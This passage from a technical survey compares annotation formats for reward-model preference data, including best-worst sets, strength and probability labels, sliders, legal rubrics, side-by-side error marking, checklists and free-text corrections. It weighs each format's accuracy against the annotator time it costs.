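Treating the pairs as independent overstates how much information a best-worst set provides. A set of four has only 12 possible answers (four choices for the best, then three for the worst), so even a perfect annotator could convey at most log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, whereas adding up the five pairs it implies would give 5 bits. The last column makes a rough correction by counting the set as 2.8 pairs, its value under the extended Bradley–Terry formula. By that count, a set whose pairs are 65% accurate is worth no more than a single pair, so annotators would have to complete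 it just as quickly for it to be as efficient.

For responses as long as those in de Langis and colleagues' data, a set of four takes 1.76 times as much reading as a pair. If only reading took time, the set would need about 70% accuracy, by the corrected count, to be worth the extra time. Four summaries of a long post take only 1.23 times as much reading as two, so the set would still be worth the extra time at 67%. Four answers to a one-line question take twice as much reading as two, so the set would need 71%.

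Deciding takes time as well. If an annotator spends a minute reading a pair of chatbot responses and ten seconds comparing them, the pair takes 70 seconds. A set of four takes about 106 seconds to read and needs four ten-second comparisons, for a total of 146 seconds. The set takes 2.1 times as long as the pair and needs an accuracy of about 72%, so it can lose only about three percentage points.

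None of the studies measured how much accuracy annotators lose when they judge a set of long responses. The loss could be small, because a best-worst set leaves out the middle pair, which is usually the hardest to judge. Its five pairs should therefore be easier on average than pairs chosen at random, which could offset some of the extra load. But an annotator who tires of reading may pick the first good response as the best and the first bad one as the worst, and skim the rest.

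Very large sets look even better by the same arithmetic, but it leaves out any loss of accuracy and the benefit of variety. A full ranking of nine chatbot responses would take about 220 seconds of reading and up to 190 seconds of comparing, nearly six times as long as one pair, and would be worth 12.3 pairs at the same accuracy. Accuracy would probably fall, though, because the annotator would have to keep more than 1,200 words of responses in mind. In the same seven minutes, the annotator could instead compare pairs of responses to almost six different prompts, and a reward model that has to score answers to all kinds of questions may learn more from those.

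## Asking how strong or how probable a preference is

A designer can ask annotators for more detail about each pair instead of showing them more responses. If reading two chatbot responses takes a minute, adding "slightly" or "much" to the choice probably takes a few seconds, so strength labels seem to add little work.

Asking how strong a preference is can order responses that nobody has compared. Suppose an annotator finds A (the tilt, with the mechanism) much better than D ("July is a summer month") but only slightly better than B (the tilt, in one line). Then B is better than D, which the plain choices "A over D" and "A over B" would not show. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use the same reasoning to explain how strength can help a reward model generalise. They add that strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. Someone choosing between a system that is usually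 good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre needs to know how much better good is than mediocre.

Unlike a plain choice, a graded answer requires annotators to know how strong or uncertain their own preference is, and to use the same words or numbers as each other for the same strength. If one person says "much better" where another would say "better", a reward model trained on their labels will treat the difference in wording as a difference in quality.

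Annotators also have to know what the number refers to. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of an answer, the vote for it will be unanimous. An annotator's confidence in A can therefore differ from the share of people who would choose A. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often people choose A, so the question that fits it best is "Out of 100 people, how many would prefer A?" Strength is a third quantity, since all 100 people might prefer A only slightly.

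### When a probability label beats a vote

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that finer labels have a statistical advantage over plain votes, assuming only that labels are unbiased on average. Unbiased here means that if 70% of people prefer A to B, annotators' labels average 70%, even if no single label is exactly right.

The 70% example shows why. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the average of n votes has a mean squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / n, or 0.21/n. A graded answer between 0 and 1 with the same average can't have a larger error than a single vote, and has a smaller one unless annotators only answer 0 or 1. If 80% of annotators answer "75%" and the rest answer "50%", the average is still 70%, but a single label has an error of 0.01, the same as the average of 21 votes.

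The paper's experiments compared votes with three-level labels, five-level labels and exact probabilities. Reward models trained on the finer labels were more accurate, both on data like the training data and on other data. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, not from people, so the experiments couldn't test the assumption that people's answers are unbiased. Votes meet this assumption automatically if the annotators are a random sample, because the share of people who choose A is the quantity being estimated. Whether graded answers meet it depends on how people use numbers.

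To make the claim more plausible, the paper suggests defining each label as a share of people, with "slightly better" meaning that 75% would prefer that response. The repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a rough check. They were 59% for "slightly better" and 74% for "much better", which we would expect if participants picked the favoured response 71% and 85% of the time, respectively. The 71% is close to the suggested 75%, but the 85% for "much better" is far from certainty.

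Now suppose annotators are overconfident, and all answer 90% when the true share is 70%. Each label is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. That is still much better than one vote, which has an expected squared error of 0.21. But averaging more labels doesn't reduce the error, because they all share the same mistake. Averaging six votes reduces the expected squared error to 0.035, which is lower than any number of these labels can reach.

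If biases differ between annotators, averaging reduces the error again. Suppose the biases have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The error of n labels is then 0.04/n, always less than a fifth of the error of n votes. The last column below shows a more realistic case, in which annotators share a bias of 0.1 but also differ from one another, and the error is 0.01 + 0.03/n.

| Annotators | Votes | Labels, same bias | Labels, biases that cancel out | Labels, mixture |
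|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 18 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With the mixture, probability labels are better than the same number of votes for up to 18 annotators. Few preference projects collect that many answers per pair, which seems to favour probability labels. But a reward model also averages over thousands of similar pairs, so a larger dataset reduces the noise in votes without reducing a shared bias.

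A shared bias does more harm when it reverses the order of two responses than when it only exaggerates the difference between them. If annotators turn 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, instead of 0.85, but it still scores the better response higher. A bias of 20 percentage points towards longer responses turns a 40% preference for the longer response into 60%, which reverses the order. Collecting votes doesn't prevent this if annotators really do prefer the longer response.

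### Probability labels for images

Collins and colleagues tested probability labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as truck, frog and airplane. Earlier researchers had collected votes from about 51 people per image. Collins and colleagues recruited 248 people on Prolific and collected about six probability labels per image for 1,000 images, most of which the earlier voters had disagreed on.

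For each image, annotators picked the most probable category and typed in its probability. They could do the same for a second category, and they ticked any categories that the image definitely didn't show. The researchers asked them to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% evenly over the categories that the person hadn't ruled out.

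The researchers then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and used cross-entropy, where lower is better, to measure how closely the classifiers' probabilities matched the earlier votes on other images. Classifiers trained on the averaged labels scored 1.37 with six probability labels per image and 1.33 with 51 votes, a difference within the margin of error. When each training step used one randomly chosen annotator's label instead of the average, the scores were 1.28 and 1.29, respectively.

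With one annotator per image, probability labels were clearly better than votes. For example, when the researchers altered the test images slightly to fool the classifiers, the penalty was 12.6 with probability labels and 19.2 with votes.

Using fewer annotators did not save time, though. A probability label took a median of 32 seconds, while a vote took 1.8. Six probability labels therefore took about 192 seconds per image, and 51 votes took about 92 (not counting a training phase for the voters). Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether their labels have any advantage once total time is counted. The method makes most sense when suitable annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

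The time ratio would be much better for text. If annotators need 70 seconds to read and compare two responses and another 10 to estimate a probability, a probability label takes only 14% longer than a vote. But the benefit might also be smaller, because much of the gain Collins and colleagues found may have come from naming a second category, which annotators can't do in a pairwise comparison. When they ignored the probabilities and gave equal weight to the two categories an annotator had named, cross-entropy rose only from 1.287 to 1.300. They take this as evidence that the probabilities help, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

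### Strength labels in reward-model training

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and strength labels for the same pairs of chatbot responses. Three to five annotators per pair first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six strength labels, scored from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"). The team left out a "both equally good" option so that annotators would look harder for differences.

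Strength labels had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This was a far closer match than Bansal and colleagues found between separate groups of annotators, partly because the annotators who gave the strength labels had just given the ratings too. Strength labels also added some detail, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

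Annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 for the raw strength labels, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair. It dropped pairs where these three were more than two points apart or their average rounded to zero, which removed roughly 30% of the pairs. Kappa rose to 0.88, but a rise was almost inevitable because, on a scale without a zero, three labels can pass both filters only if they all favour the same response. Labels of −1, −1 and 1, for example, favour Response 1 two to one, but their average rounds to zero, so the pair drops out.

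Wang and colleagues compared three training penalties. Here d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, m is the strength (1, 2 or 3), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula:

- direction only: −log σ(d)
- strength as a margin: −log σ(d − m)
- strength as a weight: −m × log σ(d)

If the reward model already scores the better response one point higher and annotators called it "much better", the penalty is 0.31 with the standard loss, 2.13 with a margin and 0.94 with a weight. The margin, which Meta used for Llama 2, keeps the penalty high until the gap between the scores is wide. The weight has the same effect as including the pair three times.

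The team tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one response is known to be better. The last column shows results for the category that requires distinguishing great chat responses from good ones.

| Training labels | Overall accuracy | Great against good |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Direction only | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Strength as a margin | 91.5% | 78.5% |
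| Strength as a weight | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Ratings, then direction only | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| Ratings, then strength as a margin | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Ratings, then strength as a weight | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Strength labels raised accuracy by 1.2 points when used as a weight and had no overall effect when used as a margin. Ratings without comparisons did about as well as the best comparison method. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore concludes that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. The best result came from training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons. Adding comparisons without strengths did not improve on ratings alone, which suggests that the strengths contributed something. However, these differences are small. Each method has only one score, and chance in the choice of test tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about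 half a point.

The preference strengths in this dataset are also less noisy than most, because each averages the ratings of up to three people who agreed on which response was better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested strengths stated by individuals, using MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and marked each preference as clear or slight. Each pair received four judgements.

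Their method avoids comparing one person's "clear" with another's. It ranks comparisons by strength within each annotator's work and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. For two comparisons, where the annotator's preference was stronger in the first, the model maximises

exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1) × exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the score differences in favour of the chosen responses. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison between equally good responses, and this comparison must rank last. With d₁ = 1.7 and d₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.42. If the annotator had marked the second preference as the stronger one, the same scores would give only 0.17, and training would adjust them. With just one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

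On RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, stated strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over ordinary training, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.414). Ranking pairs by how well the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the final result of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement among four annotators thus seems to be a better measure of preference strength than the annotators' own statements.

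Kaufmann and colleagues say that stated strength gave only a small gain, probably because the statements are noisy and the method can rank comparisons only when their strength labels differ. An annotator who marks nearly every preference as "clear" therefore provides few comparisons that the method can rank.

Response times also did poorly on MultiPref. In simulations, where times followed preference strength by design, training with response times needed only 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary training. But MultiPref's annotators also had to state strengths, judge separate qualities and give reasons, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. This supports the doubt that the drift-diffusion model's link between speed and preference strength holds for text. It also shows that a more complex format can make response times less informative than they would have been in a simpler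 one, where they require no extra work from annotators.

On MultiPref's own test pairs, even random strength labels gave better accuracy than the main version of ordinary training, apparently because the ranking method reduces overfitting. Random labels didn't help on RewardBench 2. A fair test of strength labels therefore needs a control in which the labels are shuffled.

### Sliders, split questions and distances

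A slider lets annotators place an answer between "slightly" and "much". Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, tested whether such finer scales are more reliable. People on Mechanical Turk judged how positive or negative 100 Amazon reviews were, using seven labelled points, a slider, or a blank line they clicked on. Each review received ten judgements in each format. Each scale had a one-question version, running from negative to positive, and a two-question version, which asked separately how negative and how positive the review was.

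The table shows agreement between annotators as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in the answers comes from differences between the reviews.

| | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labelled points | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Splitting the question lowered agreement for the labelled points and the slider, and made all three scales slower to use. A project would need almost two annotators with the split seven-point scale to match one with the single scale, according to the formula for averaging ratings. The averaged answers also correlated less strongly with the reviewers' own star ratings (0.83 instead of 0.88).

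Mixed reviews may explain the drop. One reviewer had been disappointed by a series of novels but was looking forward to the next one. On a single scale, most annotators would probably rate this review near the middle. With two questions, they first have to decide whether to report the disappointment, the anticipation or both. A preference format that asked separately about the advantages of each response could have the same problem. Asking which response is better and then by how much is less risky, because both answers concern the same overall judgement.

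The slider was no more reliable than seven labelled points, but it was the fastest format. A slider's starting position may influence the answer. A blank line has no starting position, but annotators agreed less when they used it.

Han and colleagues also tested a format that combines best-worst sets with distances. Annotators dragged four reviews up or down a vertical bar, using the gaps between them to show how much they differed in sentiment. This format produced noisier results than ordinary buttons for choosing the best and worst, and it placed more reviews far from the positions implied by their star ratings. Judging distances or dragging the reviews may have made the task harder, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

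They conclude that a simple slider can replace best-worst sets for large collections. They had sorted reviews into 27 ordered groups through three rounds of best-worst judgements, splitting each group into three in every round. Slider ratings produced a similar order at much lower cost. This supports using sliders for sentiment, which a review usually states openly. But when Han and colleagues used the slider to rate replies in a dialogue, a task much closer to preference labelling, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3.

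### Correcting for different uses of the scale

If annotators use a scale differently, a developer can try to learn each person's habits. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues studied when this is worthwhile (*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, 2025). Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand used an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations. For each question, the researchers used the answers of some crowdworkers to predict those of about half the group, drawn from the others. One method was a simple average, adjusted towards the usual spread of answers. The other was a neural network trained on earlier questions.

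With yes-or-no answers, the network hardly helped, needing 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five-point answers it needed 44% fewer people (about 10 instead of 18), and with 11-point answers 54% fewer. This is because the average treats each answer as a series of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is above or below 2, while the network can also learn that a certain person is harsh, so that a −1 from them is a sign that others will answer positively.

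Kagrecha and colleagues note that typical RLHF projects collect graded answers, reduce them to a win, a loss or sometimes a tie, and in effect average the results. When the researchers predicted only which side of the scale people would choose, which is closer to what a reward model learns, the reduction in answers needed was smaller, at 29% for five-point answers and 36% for 11-point ones. Training the network also requires extra answers. In their example, collecting 20 answers for each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 answers. With the network, 14 answers per question are enough, but training requires another 20,000, so the total falls by 20% to 160,000.

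Most preference projects collect between one and five labels per pair, so these savings don't apply to them directly. The experiment also had the same people answer every question, which makes their habits easy to learn. But a simpler correction needs much less data. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators stated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the team found a threshold for each person above which labels should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time, so a cautious annotator could have a lower threshold than a bold one. The team used these thresholds to select reliable pairs for testing reward models.

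A project can correct probability labels in a similar way. Suppose it takes 100 pairs that annotators labelled 90% and asks one new person to vote on each. If 70 of the votes go to the favoured response, "90%" means about 70%, give or take 5 points. The project can then replace every 90% label with 70%, which removes most of the shared bias from the earlier example. The 100 votes are worth collecting because they correct thousands of labels. But the correction is only an average, so it won't help if "90%" means 95% for short responses and 55% for long ones.

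Training annotators might prevent some of the bias. In some comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues let new annotators answer, then immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. This teaches annotators which summary to prefer, but to learn what 90% means, they would also need to hear how often their 90% answers were right.

Another option is to pay annotators by a scoring rule, a formula under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose the payment in dollars is 1 − (q − x)², where q is the annotator's stated probability that another annotator will pick A, and x is 1 if that annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 79 cents by answering 70%, 75 cents by answering 90%, and 70 cents by answering 100%. The exact formula matters, because if the payment were 1 − |q − x|,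 the same person would expect to earn the most by answering 100%.

The incentive to be honest is weak, since exaggerating by 20 points costs only four cents in the dollar. A scoring rule also doesn't make people better judges of their own uncertainty. Someone who believes that 90% of people share their taste will still answer 90%.

### Collecting more votes instead

Collecting several votes on the same pair shows how strong a preference is without asking anyone to rate its strength. In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority of three votes. If we treat this agreement as accuracy, a single vote provides 0.14 bits of information and the majority of three provides 0.22. One vote on each of three different pairs would provide 0.43 bits in total, almost twice as much as the majority vote. This supports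 Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect one label for most comparisons.

The calculation slightly undervalues repeated votes, because a majority verdict treats a three-to-nothing vote the same as a two-to-one vote. Kaufmann and colleagues' gain from agreement suggests that this difference is useful. Repeated votes are also worth the cost on the pairs a project uses for testing, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement. For most of the training data, the money is probably better spent on new pairs.

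A project with strength or confidence labels can discard the weak ones, as Wang and colleagues and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. In the summarisation project, however, dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. A label that is right 60% of the time still carries 0.03 bits, and it comes from the close pairs that are hardest for a reward model. Giving such labels less weight, as Wang and colleagues' best method does, keeps that information without treating a slight preference as a firm one.

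## Asking for rubric scores, error marks and reasons

A strength or probability label makes a verdict more precise but doesn't show why the annotator reached it. To find out, a designer can ask annotators to score each response against a rubric, mark or correct its errors, or give reasons for their verdict.

Extra questions can direct an annotator's attention. An annotator who has to score whether an answer names the right cause of Spain's hot summers will at least think about the cause, while one who just glances from B (which gives the tilt in one line) to C (which has the false story about the orbit) might not. Annotators' responses to these questions also let a developer audit the labels. For instance, B and C tied on the Spain rubric, but their sub-scores show that they lost points for different reasons.

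The third reason is a denser training signal. A choice between two long responses gives a single piece of information about several hundred words, while a mark on a false sentence shows where the fault is. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for training on such labels but acknowledges that running several reward models takes more computing power and that someone has to work out by hand which types of feedback suit each new task.

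### Rubrics and comparisons of legal work

The most direct test of rubrics against comparisons is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged responses to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or finding weaknesses in a motion. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses at three quality levels, following instructions that set six qualities, including depth of analysis and handling of ambiguity, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". The study treated the intended order of quality as correct.

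For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses with a rubric or compared all three pairs of responses, with no ties allowed. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria and an average of 13. Most criteria awarded points for required content, and some deducted points for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
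|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate", after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap between comparisons and rubrics is 13 percentage points in the first row and much larger in the second because the second row pools all the lawyers who judged a task. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each is right 66.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The actual pooled results were close to this. Comparisons put 91% of pairs in the intended order, and rubrics put 57%. The rank correlation widens the gap further because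 a random order scores 0 on it, not 50%.

Pooling more comparisons brings the result closer to what most annotators prefer, while pooling more rubric scores brings it closer to whatever the rubric measures. Yang and colleagues point out that extra annotators can't correct a rubric that measures the wrong thing. The first row applies to a preference project that collects one label per pair.

The times in the table understate how much longer rubric scoring takes than comparison, because a comparison covers two responses and a rubric score covers one. A lawyer needs 1.92 minutes to rank a pair by comparing the responses and 9.46 minutes by giving each a rubric score. For three responses, the totals are 5.8 and 14.2 minutes. With six responses, comparing all 15 pairs would take 29 minutes, about the same as scoring each response once.

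### Length and tied criteria

Length seems to explain part of the comparisons' success. The response from the higher level was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and "excellent" responses were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. But the lawyers can't have relied on length alone, because always picking the longer response would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To find out how much, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge some of their pairs again. The "excellent" response stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by as much as it had been shorter before. For example, if the "excellent" response had 1,400 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version had about 2,100. Over 300 comparisons, the share of choices for the "excellent" response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

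Suppose length adds L points to the share when the better response is longer and takes away L points when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q points in both cases:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the two responses were equally long, the lawyers would pick the "excellent" one 57% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 54.2% for rubrics. However, length may have helped the rubric scores too, since a longer response has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The estimate of Q is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

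Some of the length effect may not be bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have improved the weaker response while lengthening it. But the lawyers' speed suggests that they skimmed. They made three comparisons in less than six minutes, enough time to read about 1,400 words at an ordinary speed, while the length differences suggest that three responses to a task usually totalled several thousand words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer response may explain part of the time saved.

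The rubrics themselves often failed to separate better responses from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different quality levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" responses, the better one earned more points on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. In a rubric of 13 criteria, that is on average about 1.8 criteria favouring the better response and 1.4 favouring the worse one. The order of the totals therefore depended on very few criteria, and these favoured the better response only slightly more often than the worse one.

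The rubrics also may not have measured what the experiment varied. In a sample of 84 criteria from five rubrics, 80% related to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether the required points are present can't show that one response handles an ambiguous clause better than another. For the same reason, a criterion such as "names the tilt of the Earth's axis" gives A and B the same score.

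Adding up rubric scores can hide a difference that the separate scores show. When the language model GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, average points for required content rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 across the three levels, but average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" responses scored lowest. Removing the deductions made the model's scores much more accurate but hardly affected the lawyers'. A team that keeps the sub-scores can find a problem like this and change the weights later.

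Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that better rubrics might have performed better. The advantage of comparisons may be smaller for real legal work, which is often strong in one respect and weak in another, whereas all six qualities rose and fell together in their study. A test with mixed qualities found a similar advantage, but GPT-5.4 was the judge. The instructions to Claude may also have left stylistic traces that a lawyer could notice without engaging with the substance. The team doesn't recommend comparisons for every purpose, since a preference contains no reasons and a rubric can be audited criterion by criterion.

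The experiment is good evidence against ranking similar responses by their total scores on a long rubric, but much weaker evidence that quick comparisons of long texts are accurate.

### Marking errors side by side

More detailed labels did better for judging translations. In the standard method, a professional translator reads one translation at a time, highlights every error, gives it a category such as accuracy or style, and marks it as major or minor. The marks add up to a score. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two others. In one, translators marked errors in two translations side by side. In the other, they only said which of the same two translations was better, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats.

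| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation (one at a time = 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. It was highest with side-by-side marking, though only slightly so for Chinese.

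The low number of ties in the first column is a sign of noise, because two equally good translations get different scores if a translator notices a shared error in only one of them. When translators saw two translations from Chinese separately, they highlighted shared errors consistently only 27% of the time. When they saw them side by side, this rose to 68% (and from 45% to 79% for German). Consistency also rose for translations that hadn't appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese, perhaps because comparing translations had taught the translators what to look for.

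Seeing both versions also drew translators' attention to more serious errors. For Chinese, they marked 26% fewer errors, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. They had labelled some of these as style or terminology errors in the one-at-a-time format. In a sample of 50 passages, however, Song and colleagues found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in that format.

Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side marking identifies translations of equal quality more reliably, while plain ranking is cheaper but misses subtle differences. They suggest that ranking increases cognitive load because annotators must weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once, whereas marking lets them deal with one error at a time. This is plausible, but they didn't measure cognitive load.

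Their evidence that ranking misses differences is mixed. One pair of German translation systems differed significantly under both marking formats but not under ranking. Across all ten pairs of systems, though, ranking showed a significant difference in eight and side-by-side marking in six. Nobody knows the true order, and the team deliberately chose systems of similar quality, so the extra differences could be real or false alarms.

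Side-by-side marking takes three times as long per translation as ranking, so anyone who only wants to know which system is better can rank three times as many translations for the same money. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement over one-at-a-time marking, because the team collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the others in 2024.

Detail probably helped more here than in the legal study for two reasons. Translators can check each mark against the source text, and they marked errors with both versions in view, while the lawyers scored each response separately. Part of the legal rubrics' weakness may therefore come from separate scoring rather than from the criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a comparison instead of to produce a score, but they didn't test this with their lawyers.

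### Yes-or-no checklists

Annotators can answer a yes-or-no question without deciding how good something must be to count as "good". In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), annotators looked at one AI-generated video at a time and gave it a pass or a fail for a specific fault, such as a deformed body or impossible physics. Five annotators also tried pairwise comparison on a subset. Raw agreement was 77.3% with pass-or-fail labels and 54.7% with comparisons.

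The raw agreement figures exaggerate the difference between pass-or-fail labels and comparisons. If they give the share of matching answers between two annotators, the kappa values that Lian and colleagues report imply a chance agreement of about 55% for pass-or-fail labels and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement can be as low as 30% only with at least four possible answers, so the comparisons probably gave annotators more ways to disagree. Corrected for chance, agreement was still higher with pass-or-fail labels (0.49) than with comparisons (0.35). This may be because annotators can see a deformed hand in a single video but may be unable to rank two videos without deformed hands.

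The drawback, as with other ratings, is that videos can tie. If seven of ten videos pass, the labels show which video is better in 21 of the 45 pairs. That may be enough to train a model to avoid deformed hands, but not to choose the best of several acceptable videos.

Lian and colleagues also attribute about 89% agreement to a longer yes-or-no checklist from *VisionReward* (2024). This figure may overstate agreement, because *VisionReward* derives its yes-or-no questions from graded options. Suppose a five-level scale becomes four questions, which ask whether a video is at least level 2, 3, 4 or 5. Two annotators who choose levels 3 and 4 disagree on the scale but give the same answer to three of the four questions. If the 89% counts derived answers like these, part of the agreement comes from splitting the scale into yes-or-no questions.

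### Corrections and written reasons

Annotators can also correct a response or say in their own words what is wrong with it. In 2026, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues tested four feedback formats in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. Participants watched short clips, each with an AI-written description. One description read "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the person was carrying paper towels. One group answered yes or no when asked if the description was accurate. The other groups marked the wrong words, replaced them, or wrote free text. The 136 participants received extra course credit and judged up to 100 clips in 30 minutes.

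Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking. Correcting and free text took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. The team scored quality by splitting each description into parts, such as the action and the object, and calculating the share that a participant handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, but the scoring favoured it, because adding accurate details could earn more than full marks, while a yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1.

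Quality was highest with free text for the first three quarters of the session, but fell below that of marking and correcting in the last quarter. By then, participants writing free text were also working faster than those making corrections. This looks like satisficing, since people can shorten a comment without leaving anything visibly blank, but have to attend to particular words to correct a sentence.

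Shahriari and colleagues then fine-tuned two video models with each type of label and tested whether the models could distinguish accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

| Label | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results and yes-or-no answers did well for their price. But the test used only ten clips, so chance could easily explain a difference of ten points. The prompts also contained the participant's feedback, so a model could score well by reading the word "no" there, without learning to check a video.

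It is cheaper to collect short answers and have a language model expand them into sentences. For Video-LLaVA, expanding corrections raised accuracy from 68% to 82%, but expanding yes-or-no answers lowered it from 65% to 26%. A correction contains the information the sentence needs, but when the answer was only "no", the language model had to invent what was wrong.

More detailed labels don't always improve a reward model either. For AI-generated images, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) found that reward models trained on overall preferences fitted the data better than those trained on several separate attributes, and cost less if every extra attribute costs the same to label. People who compared the images that the two kinds of model selected had no clear favourite. The study suggests that its models for the detailed labels may have been too simple to use all the information.

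*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) makes explanations easier for a reward model to use. An annotator compares two clips of a simulated robot and marks the time steps that decided the choice. During training, the method calculates which steps most influence the reward model's scores and adds a penalty when they differ from the ones the annotator marked. The reward model should then learn to prefer the right clip because of relevant behaviour, such as the robot stumbling, rather than how the robot was standing at the start.

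With 700 error-free comparisons, the method clearly learned faster in one of three simulated environments. In the other two, its average was higher but the confidence intervals overlapped, and in the long run both methods reached the same reward. The advantage persisted in several tests with typical human errors in the comparisons. But a program gave all the answers and took its explanations from an agent that had already learned the task. A person would mark steps less precisely and would need time to mark them.

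Karalus accepts that marking takes more mental effort and argues that faster learning may reduce the total work. Whether it does depends on how much time marking adds relative to the comparison itself. If comparing two short clips takes about four seconds, as it did in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, and marking the steps adds six, marking saves time only if it reduces the number of comparisons by more than 60%. For two chatbot responses that take a minute to read, six extra seconds would require a reduction of only about 10%, though explaining a choice between two texts would probably take longer.

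### When the extra answers earn their time

An extra question is most likely to be worth the time it takes when an annotator can answer it by pointing to something, such as a mistranslated word or a deformed hand. Annotators can't do this when they rate whether a response "shows good judgement". They also can't do it when they are asked whether an explanation of astronomy is correct but don't know the subject, and the project then records a guess as fact.

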